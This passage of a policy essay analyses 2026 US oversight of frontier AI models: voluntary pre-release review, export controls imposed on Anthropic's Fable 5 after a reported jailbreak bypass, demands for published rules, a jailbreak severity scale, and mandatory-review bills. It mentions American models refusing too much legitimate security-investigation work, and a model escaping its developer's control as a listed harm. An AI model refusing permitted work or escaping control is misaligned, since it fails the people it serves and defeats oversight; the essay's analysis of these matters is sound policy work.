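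According to BGR, a lobbying firm, the May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to partners, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed allows up to 30. BGR called the voluntary framework a "workable starting point", but Sean Cooksey, its managing director and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, noted that companies still feared the framework would later become mandatory.

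Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. But a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly decide which models the framework covers. Smaller developers and those with open models worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House denies that it is in the business of "picking winners and losers". This denial is harder to believe because three of the largest developers edited a document that their smaller competitors could not read.

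### Correcting the scheme as it runs

The officials can fairly claim to have moved quickly. They finished the framework within 60 days of the order, while Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law after years of attempts. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that the review of GPT-5.6 was the first time through the process and that the participants would learn how to improve it.

Some people outside the government also want to start with voluntary review, but as a step toward mandatory review. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under government oversight. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them to enter the US market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.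 Hassabis treats the voluntary stage as a trial of the tests, whereas Trump's order doesn't require officials to decide at any point whether the trial has worked.

A review scheme can be corrected only if someone notices its mistakes and is willing to point them out. When Amazon reported the Fable 5 bypass, the government and the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was. A source told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. Several companies learned from this and began drafting one, but only after customers had lost the model. That mistake was public. If officials misjudge a model in a confidential review, the only people able to object may be government employees and a developer that needs the government's goodwill.

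Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary pledges of 2023, told Sanger that the Biden administration had recognised at the time that they were not sufficient and had followed up with an executive order for that reason. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies.

Secrecy also removes one way of holding companies to a voluntary promise, because outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept commitments they have not seen. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the White House accord of September partly because its flexible commitments are public, so the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke them.

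### Whether taking part is still voluntary

Officials insist that the review is voluntary. When a source told Axios in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" to release GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

This describes the order accurately. But two weeks earlier, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) had reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI had good reason to take his wishes seriously so soon after the export controls on Anthropic. The same report also gives some evidence for the defence, because a source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Fear of the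 same treatment therefore can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the export-control directive was the mandatory preclearance that Trump's order had ruled out. This slightly overstates the case, because Lutnick acted after the launch and under a different law. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) raises the more precise question of how voluntary the review can be when the government imposed controls on a developer that had cooperated. Anthropic's experience suggests that participating in review does not protect a developer, and that refusing a later request to withdraw a model can have severe consequences.

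Even a small risk of an order can make a company comply with a request that officials probably wouldn't enforce. Suppose that each day of a withdrawal costs a developer five times as much as a day of delay before launch, because it disrupts customers' work. An 18-day withdrawal like Fable 5's would then cost as much as 90 days of delay. If accepting a 13-day delay like GPT-5.6's removes the risk of an order, the developer should accept whenever it thinks the chance of an order is above 13 ÷ 90, or about 14%. If a day of withdrawal costs only twice as much as a day of delay, the threshold is about 36%. Both ratios are invented for illustration.

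Defenders can reply that the companies speak well of the process. Altman called the GPT-5.6 review "very productive" and said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review too. He had an obvious reason to please officials, but he had also told his staff in June that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model", so he was willing to criticise the part he disliked. He may value the testing and object to limits on customers.

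The timing also supports the defenders' case. Lutnick issued his order seven weeks before the framework was complete, and he is not known to have issued a similar one since. If the framework gives developers and officials a settled way to deal with a dangerous model, the scheme could work quite differently from what happened in June.

Their most important reply is that any scheme needs an emergency power. If officials learned that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, they could not leave it on sale just because its developer had volunteered for testing. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, came close to this argument when he defended the export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that he presented them as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic disputes Sacks's account, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the principle. Days before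 the order, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks.

A scheme can be voluntary even if the government holds an emergency power. A restaurant can freely join a hygiene programme even though inspectors could close it during an outbreak. But the choice is no longer free if the inspectors hint that they will close restaurants that don't join. Kessler's remark to Congress about the tools at BIS's disposal came close to such a hint.

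Officials could answer this worry without giving up the power. They could promise that declining a review will never by itself be grounds for export controls, and describe the kinds of danger that would justify them. Amodei wanted the blocking power to come with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Cato Institute likes the flexibility of voluntary commitments but complains that companies still don't know when, how, or on what justification the government may intervene.

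## The case for published rules, deadlines and reasons

Five Democratic senators, a coalition of 28 organisations, some smaller AI developers and Anthropic have all objected, in some form, to government testing rules that outsiders cannot read. This objection is compatible with welcoming the testing itself. They differ in how much of the process they want written down and in their reasons for asking.

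### Who wants what

The senators made the most detailed demands. In a letter dated 3 August (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), they sent nine requests to six officials, including Lutnick and Cairncross, and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. They wanted to know what standards officials use to restrict a model, under which laws, and who decides. They also asked how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a developer can repair, and a capability that is too dangerous to allow. Finally, they asked what legal authority an official has to mention export controls when telling a developer to change a model, and how the government records such informal pressure.

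All five belong to the opposition party, and midterm elections were three months away. They also openly stated an institutional interest. Congress delegated the power over export controls, so it expects to hear how officials use it.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations made a narrower demand, asking Trump in a letter to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts. Gold (2026) noted in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signatories included both conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and consumer groups such as Public Citizen. They probably want the text for different purposes, and their alliance may not last long once it is published. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for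 enforceable federal rules, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another signatory, told Nolan that he feared a "de facto licensing regime".

Smaller and open-source developers have a commercial interest in published rules. According to Nolan, some companies that work with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit one for review, or what would happen if they did. The framework reportedly requires the government to hold submitted models in high-security environments and limits employees' access to them, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. A start-up whose engineers use their new model every day would want to know about such a limit before volunteering the model for review.

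When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" and for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Its motives are fairly obvious, since it had just lost its newest model for 18 days and equal rules would also bind its competitors. But Anthropic didn't foresee the order that took Fable 5 off the market, even though it says it had been working with officials since April on the approach behind Executive Order 14409.

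Anthropic's experience shows a gap in the coalition's demand. Lutnick acted under export-control law, so publishing the framework would not have helped anyone predict when such an order would come. The senators asked about both the framework and the use of export-control law.

### What secrecy costs developers and users

The first argument for publication is that it helps developers plan. A developer has to book computing power and promise launch dates before it knows exactly what a model will be able to do. It may ask the government whether the model is covered, but it may get only a yes or no, which is too little to plan around because it doesn't show where the threshold is or how close the model came to it.

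De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether officials will review its model. She points out that for decades US export rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified.

The comparison is only partly apt because engineers choose the length of a key, whereas a model's hacking ability can't be set in advance and has to be measured after training. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screening test that developers can apply themselves. One candidate is the computing power used in training. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's is 10²⁵. She accepts that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because cheap further training can make a model much more capable. Developers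 could still use it to tell whether to expect a review, even if a classified test decided the result.

Much of the harm from a sudden withdrawal falls on users, who have less control over it than the developer does. A developer can call officials and offer concessions, while its customers find out when the model stops working. Suppose a hospital needs ten days to move a system to another model. If it gets no notice, it loses ten days of service, whether the restriction lasts 18 days or a year. Ten days' notice would prevent that loss. Notice therefore matters more to this hospital than a limit on how long restrictions last, though the limit matters more to a customer that can't switch at all.

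The senators also argued that developers become too cautious when they don't know what will alarm officials. As an example, they wrote that the company OpenAI's agents broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American frontier models refused too much of the work. Government secrecy probably wasn't the main cause of those refusals. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, and so before Lutnick's order, it had already widened the range of harmless requests the model would block, for example.

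The argument's other premise is that companies that see the framework early gain an advantage over their rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited a draft, so they could time their launches around its terms, prepare for the security requirements and explain to customers what a review involves, while their rivals could not. The 28 organisations warned that this might entrench the largest companies, but they didn't cite a lost customer or a delayed product.

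For most small developers, the disadvantage is still hypothetical, because their models are well below the frontier or appear to be exempt as open-weight models. Nolan reports that some people expect the exemption to help companies that are catching up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Secrecy would most hurt a company that was about to cross the threshold and didn't know it.

### Lon Fuller's account of law

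Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, set out the principle behind these complaints in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about King Rex, who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code of law but keeps it secret, and his subjects resent it. Fuller concluded that rules can guide people only if they are general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with each other, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and if officials follow them.

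Lutnick's order does badly on several of these counts. It applied to one company, and officials had published no standard for it beforehand. It took effect immediately and depended on nationality checks that Anthropic couldn't make. The conditions for lifting it also seemed to change overnight.

Fuller's principles are harder to apply to the framework, because he was writing about rules that people must obey, and developers can in principle decline to take part. The principles apply only to the extent that declining is risky.

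Fuller also thought that some government tasks don't suit this kind of rule, especially allocating scarce resources, where officials have to weigh many changing factors. Choosing which organisations get a model early looks like such a task. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access and that officials had published no criteria for choosing them. Criteria would help to rule out favouritism, but an applicant probably still couldn't work out its place in the queue. Fuller's principles better fit a restriction on one model because of one reported flaw, which is much closer to the decisions courts make.

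His critic H. L. A. Hart objected that a wicked law could satisfy all eight principles. A foolish law could too. If the government published a ban on every model able to find a software bug, its interventions would be predictable without making anyone better off.

### Six demands, applied to June 2026

The senators asked about most of the following protections in general terms, and De Mooy states several of them more precisely. The 14-day and one-week limits are illustrations.

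1. A published trigger. Officials would announce which capabilities and which kinds of jailbreak can lead to a restriction, and could keep the tests themselves classified. In June, officials and Anthropic would then have argued about whether Amazon's report met that description. If the test was whether attackers gained something that other models on sale couldn't give them, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would have been directly relevant, and CAISI could have checked it.
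2. A deadline for review. De Mooy wants a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. This would have made no difference to Fable 5, which officials restricted after its launch. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 either, but OpenAI could have given its customers a latest possible date.
3. Written reasons. Officials would explain the decision, the evidence and the standard they applied, and remove only what national security requires. Lutnick's letter described no incident. With proper reasons, Anthropic would have known on the first evening whether officials wanted it to repair a classifier or to keep out users linked to China.
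4. Conditions for ending a restriction. An order would name the repair or the test that ends it, and would lapse on a set date unless officials renewed it. If the order of 12 June had lasted 14 days, Lutnick would have had to justify renewing it for Fable 5 on 26 June.
5. A route of appeal. Someone other than the original decision-maker would hear the developer's technical evidence. An ordinary lawsuit is too slow for this, as Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, found. A panel with one week to rule could have decided by about 19 June. Anthropic might not have used it, though, since it needed the same officials' goodwill for its next model.
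6. Notice to users. Officials would announce a restriction and its basis promptly, and give customers time to switch except in an emergency. Fable 5's users lost access about five hours after the order. Advance notice would also have told attackers to hurry, so officials would probably have called June an emergency. They could still have told users that night what would bring the model back.

De Mooy would also limit officials to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Lutnick relied on named laws, but his restriction had no end date, which the fourth demand would rule out.

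Officials could avoid several of these duties by declaring an emergency, so the senators asked for standards for emergency action. A time limit is probably the better protection. Almost any danger can look urgent on the first day, but by the fifteenth, testers have had time to examine the evidence, and officials would have to justify their decision in light of it.

Someone would also have to enforce the rules. Trump could publish all six protections and ignore them a month later, because developers can't sue under his order. Publication would at least let everyone see that he was breaking them. De Mooy suggests requiring a report to an inspector general or to Congress when reviewers fail to disclose what they should. The senators think the process ultimately needs a statute, and some bills would put deadlines into law.

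### How to grade a jailbreak

A published trigger has to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. The severity scale that developers began drafting in June is meant to do this, and Anthropic outlined four criteria for it on 30 June. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (no more than informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The criteria are:

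- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar scheme. It gives the criteria slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains what the lowest and highest scores mean, which is enough to try the scheme on two imaginary cases.

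In one case, a user asks a model to tidy up a program, and the model lists security flaws that free models also find. Anyone can do this with a single prompt. In the other, a team of specialists takes two months and a large computing budget to find a sequence of prompts that makes the model work as if it had no safeguards. The model then discovers unknown flaws and writes malware, but an expert has to guide it throughout.

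| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Tidy-up prompt | Two-month attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Similar abilities to a model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | An expert must steer it | A novice can run it with little effort | 3 | 0 |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |
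| Plain sum | | | 7 | 6 |

The tidy-up prompt gets 1 for breadth because it works on many programs but does only one kind of task. If the scores were added together, this nearly harmless prompt would outrank the dangerous attack. Both schemes avoid that by treating capability gain differently from the other scores. In Anthropic's draft, a gain of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. The forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should keep the prompt's rating low however easy it is to use, and should also limit how much the attack's rating falls for being hard to find.

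A jailbreak's rating can rise or fall over time. If someone posted the two-month attack online, its discoverability would rise from 0 to 3 and its sum from 6 to 9. Anthropic's example of a fall is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer from the same model would not help an attacker. A government that restricts a model because of a jailbreak's rating should therefore recheck the rating regularly.

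In June the scale would have narrowed the dispute, though not settled it, because both sides would have known which measurement could prove them wrong. Anthropic's tests implied that Amazon's technique had a capability gain of about zero. Officials claimed that the workaround gave users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, which implied the maximum gain.

Governments would still have to decide what to do at each level of a severity scale. Anthropic has promised only its own responses, such as deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in the systems that security teams already use for software flaws. The best known, CVSS, grades severity, while a later one, SSVC, helps teams decide how urgently to act. Officials would need something more like SSVC if they wanted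 a rating to trigger an intervention.

Anthropic's draft also lets an assessor raise a rating above the calculated level, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix, but never lower it. This is sensible caution for a company deciding which flaw to fix first. A government with the same discretion could raise a modest score enough to justify a restriction, and the developer would again be unable to predict the result.

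### Who should write the scale

The scheme went from an outline to a first industry version in less than five months, but it is not ready for official use. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme in the meantime. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the forum also plans to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. The US government is not known to have adopted the scheme.

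Critics object that developers are drafting the standard by which others will judge them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* raised this objection about Anthropic the day Fable 5 returned, although it agreed with the company that the jailbreak was minor at most. Tom's Hardware found the forum's version "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

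The scale does seem to favour developers in one way. It measures capability gain against the tools already available, so every powerful new model can raise the baseline. Suppose five companies release models that will all find a certain class of flaw for anyone who asks. A jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a sixth model then scores zero, even though attackers are much better equipped than they were before the first release. The scale doesn't measure how dangerous the models on the market have become together.

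*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies set the levels instead. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as the government already grades nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Such a scale could measure danger in absolute terms. But it would take longer to change, and the agencies would still need the developers' data on how jailbreaks work.

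A compromise would let companies help write the scale but leave the scoring to someone else. Amazon's part in the drafting is some protection, since its researchers reported the Fable 5 bypass, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. Rivals have a reason to challenge each other's low scores, but they all benefit from a scale that produces few high ones. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, so it may already have enough experience to score a jailbreak without relying on the developer's comparison.

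## The case for mandatory review by statute

Even if the White House published its whole framework, a developer could still decline a review, and the next president could withdraw the rules. Supporters of mandatory review want Congress to solve both problems by passing a statute. They argue that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme when it matters most, and that only a statute binds the government as well as the developer.

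### Why supporters don't trust a voluntary scheme

Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence subcommittee that oversees the National Security Agency (NSA). On 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He accepted that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but did not trust that such cooperation would always be the norm. According to MeriTalk, he also argued in November that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

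No American developer is known to have refused testing by the US government, so his argument is about what a developer might do later. Incentives support his argument, because a developer has little reason to refuse review of a model it expects to pass. It has the strongest reason to refuse when it suspects that the model is dangerous and a rival is about to launch, which is also when the government most needs to see the model.

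The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria for coverage are too narrow, or if reviews are too short. A legal duty to take part would solve only the first problem, because Congress could still set criteria that are too narrow or reviews that are too short.

How free developers are to leave voluntary review is debatable now that the Commerce Department has used export controls against Anthropic. But that pressure depends on who is in office and how far they will stretch a law written for other purposes. Supporters of a statute can reasonably prefer an explicit legal duty to the implied threat of export controls.

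Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump on 11 May, three weeks before his order, praising his reported plan to screen frontier models but urging him to have Congress write it into law. The group argued that the next administration could easily reverse an order, as Trump had reversed Biden's. Conservative groups also wrote to him that month in favour of mandatory testing.

The letter proposed ways to enforce a review without waiting for Congress to act. Federal contracts would depend on a developer completing the tests and "receiving a greenlight for release", which would make the review practically mandatory for a company with large government contracts. Developers would also have to report cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence.

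Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted to guard against bias by having an agency's reviewers step aside while that agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. The rule would matter immediately for Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so someone would have to decide whether it disqualified only the Pentagon officials involved or the NSA's testers too.

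### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November. It is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. MeriTalk describes its main terms:

- The Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
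- Before first releasing a covered model, the developer would give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. It would do the same before deploying a substantially modified version.
- The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- The review would last 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more.
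- The developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.
- If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

When the sponsors announced the bill, New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the NSA would get "full access" and could extend a review only once.

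Unlike Trump's order, which covers only cyber capabilities and disclaims mandatory licensing in section 3(c), the bill also covers weapons and makes the review compulsory. The biggest change is that a developer would usually have to comply with a recommendation before it could launch, whereas it can ignore one from UK AISI.

Gottheimer has been fairly open about wanting officials to test a model and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes", as he told a reporter in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. He also insists that the bill "isn't about stopping AI". In most cases it probably wouldn't stop a release, but it would if the NSA recommended removing a model's ability to write attacks on browsers and the developer could not do so without ruining the model's ability to write ordinary code.

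### Larch under the bill

Suppose Congress had passed the bill and the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from the earlier calendar, was preparing the same launch. Assume the review period starts when the NSA receives the model. The dates are again invented.

1. On 1 March 2027 the developer gives the NSA the model and the required information.
2. On 31 March the first 30 days end. The NSA has found something worrying in Larch's answers about viruses and extends the review.
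3. On 20 April it recommends a stronger filter on virology questions.
4. On 11 May, after three weeks of work, the developer finishes the filter and releases Larch.
5. In July the developer wants to give Larch new tools that make it much better at finding software flaws. If this counts as a substantial modification, a second review begins, and it could last until September.

Larch launches 71 days after the developer hands it over. The invented calendar for the executive order took 80 days, so the mandatory scheme is not obviously slower. Unlike the order, it also gives the developer a last day for the review, 30 April. If the NSA had made no recommendations, the developer could have promised customers that date back in March.

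But the 60-day limit applies only to the NSA's examination of the model, not to the repair. If the NSA wanted to test the new filter before accepting it, the launch could slip well past 11 May. The developer also couldn't know in March what the NSA would ask for, so the bill would make the timing of an intervention much more predictable than its content.

Much also depends on what counts as release. If giving Larch to a few water utilities and banks counts, they would have to wait for the NSA like everyone else and would lose some of the head start that the executive order tries to give defenders.

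### Whether a statute would bind the government

If the bill had been law in June 2026, the NSA would have examined Fable 5 before launch, but the agency might still have missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within days. In the earlier example, where a tester has a 2% chance of finding a flaw each day, the chance of missing it after 60 days is 30%.

A statute that only adds a review before launch leaves officials with all the powers they already have to act after launch. Under such a statute, Lutnick could have acted exactly as he did, unless Congress had also limited his use of export controls. A statute therefore binds the government only if it takes away some of those powers.

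Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

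Lutnick would have struggled to meet that standard with Amazon's report, which is presumably part of the appeal for Anthropic. The thresholds are so high that a model likely to help someone cause $900 million of damage and injure 40 people would stay on sale. But a judge could be a real check on officials, who would have to present evidence that the developer could answer. Congress could keep the judge's role and set lower thresholds.

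The draft would keep developers under supervision before launch. They would have to test their models and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

### Automatic clearance at the deadline

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would let a developer release a model if the government missed its review deadline. This would protect the developer from an endless review, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the NSA had too few testers to finish in time.

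Suppose the NSA can complete two reviews a month and developers submit three models, so the backlog grows by one model a month. With a 60-day limit, the NSA would start missing deadlines after about four months, when a new submission would have four models, or two months of work, ahead of it. From then on, about one model in three would be released without a completed review. With a 30-day limit, the NSA would start missing deadlines after two months, but the share would be the same, so the extension to 60 days would only delay the effects of a lasting staff shortage.

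The NSA could respond by making each review shorter, which would hide the shortage without solving it. Or it could protect itself by sending every developer a long list of cautious recommendations on day 59. Developers could exploit the shortage by submitting models when they knew the testers were busy.

Supporters reasonably reply that the alternative is worse. Without automatic clearance, the same staff shortage would produce a growing queue of models that nobody had found anything wrong with, and an official who disliked a company could hold back its model by not finishing the review. Congress can at least see from a missed deadline that the reviewers need more people. The NSA could also examine the most capable models first, so that those it did not reach in time would mostly be less dangerous.

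Automatic clearance at the deadline gives developers certainty about the review, but the public bears the risk when reviewers fall behind. Congress could keep the deadline and reduce that risk by letting an unreviewed model go only to a limited group of customers at first, or by letting officials ask a judge for more time if they had already found something serious. It could also require the developer to disclose that the review was incomplete, since a hospital might otherwise assume that any model on sale had passed.

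More money for testers would help most, but Congress would have to send it to the agency that does the reviews. In June a bipartisan draft proposed authorising $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But Gottheimer and Lawler would give the reviews to the NSA.

### Models that change every week

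A fixed review period suits a product that stays the same after release, but developers keep updating their AI models. If every weekly update needed its own 30-day review, the NSA would be running four or five reviews of one model at any time, and each improvement, including fixes, would reach users a month late. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and a law that made it wait a month would have left users exposed to those flaws in the meantime.

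The bill avoids this by requiring a new review only after a "substantial" modification, but it can be hard to decide what counts as substantial. If each weekly update raised a model's score on a hacking test by 1%, nobody would call any of them substantial, but after a year the score would be 68% higher. Officials could catch this by comparing each update with the last version they reviewed, rather than with the previous week's. The developer would then need a test it could run itself to know when it was close to needing a new review.

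Changes to safeguards are harder to classify. Loosening a filter that blocks too many harmless questions does not make the model more capable, but it may make dangerous help much easier to get. One workable rule would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately and require them to notify the NSA before weakening any.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed regulating developers instead of individual models, which would avoid much of the problem. The group pointed out in its letter that a system's abilities also come from the software built around the model and the computing power it uses, so a threshold based on the model alone may soon be obsolete. It suggested covering any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. A company would then know well in advance that it was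 covered, even if it didn't know which update would need a review.

The group also called reviews before release "necessary but insufficient", because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos before any general release. It wanted developers to report serious incidents whether or not the model was on the market. These reports would also cover the weeks between substantial modifications.

### The European Union's powers

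The European Union has a binding law for the largest models but doesn't require approval before release. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be well before launch.

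The provider must also keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model. It has to evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and then reduce the serious risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

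But a provider that has notified the Commission doesn't have to wait for a reply. Larch's developer could notify it in January and launch on 1 March without a reply. The Commission could still restrict the model in June, after customers had built products on it. The European system avoids the delay of a mandatory review but carries a greater risk of the kind of disruption that Fable 5's users suffered. The duties are public, so a developer can at least check its own compliance before launch.

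It is not clear whether the Commission has yet restricted a model or fined a provider under these powers. Four months is too short to tell how it will use them.

### Rival bills and their prospects

Like the European law, several American bills would let officials act against a model without requiring them to approve it first. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits of large developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

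The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared. It also covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would have no such earnings, so it could fall outside the law in its first months unless officials treated it as a version of an older one.

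| Proposal or law | Must a developer wait before release? | What officials could order | Main limit on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Yes, up to 60 days, plus time for changes | Changes that the NSA recommends | Automatic clearance at the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | No general waiting period | Suspension or restriction of development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Slowdown or shutdown | A covered incident; consultation with other agencies |
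| Anthropic's draft | No government waiting period | A halt, through a judge | High thresholds for harm; other agencies barred |
| EU AI Act | No | Risk reduction, restriction or withdrawal | Duties and powers set out in public law |

A statute could also keep government testing voluntary. Under the June text of H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026), developers could enter voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations. Putting the testing programme in statute would make it harder for a future president to abolish, but a developer could still refuse to take part.

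Senators proposed mandatory review well before Mythos. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a bill that would have created an office to evaluate models for national-security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones. The senators introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill less than eight weeks before the end of the current Congress, so they will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in January.

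They will then face a more favourable Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A veto is quite possible, since Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation in September and his order disclaims mandatory licensing. To override one, a united Democratic party would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

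## The case for leaving release decisions to developers and private evaluators

Some people think the government should have no part in deciding when a developer releases a model. They argue that review takes time the United States can't spare, that voluntary review turns into licensing, that officials who control releases can favour some developers over others, and that American courts are wary of letting officials restrain publication in advance. They would leave the decision to developers and rely on private evaluators for the outside check.

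Few people want to leave release decisions entirely to developers and private evaluators. David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, is the best-known critic of government review, but even he accepted a short, voluntary review. His objections had their greatest effect in May 2026, when Trump abandoned an executive order on the day he was due to sign it.

### The order Trump didn't sign in May

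Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full draft order. Under it, developers could have voluntarily given the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The draft contained, word for word, the final order's sentence disclaiming mandatory licensing.

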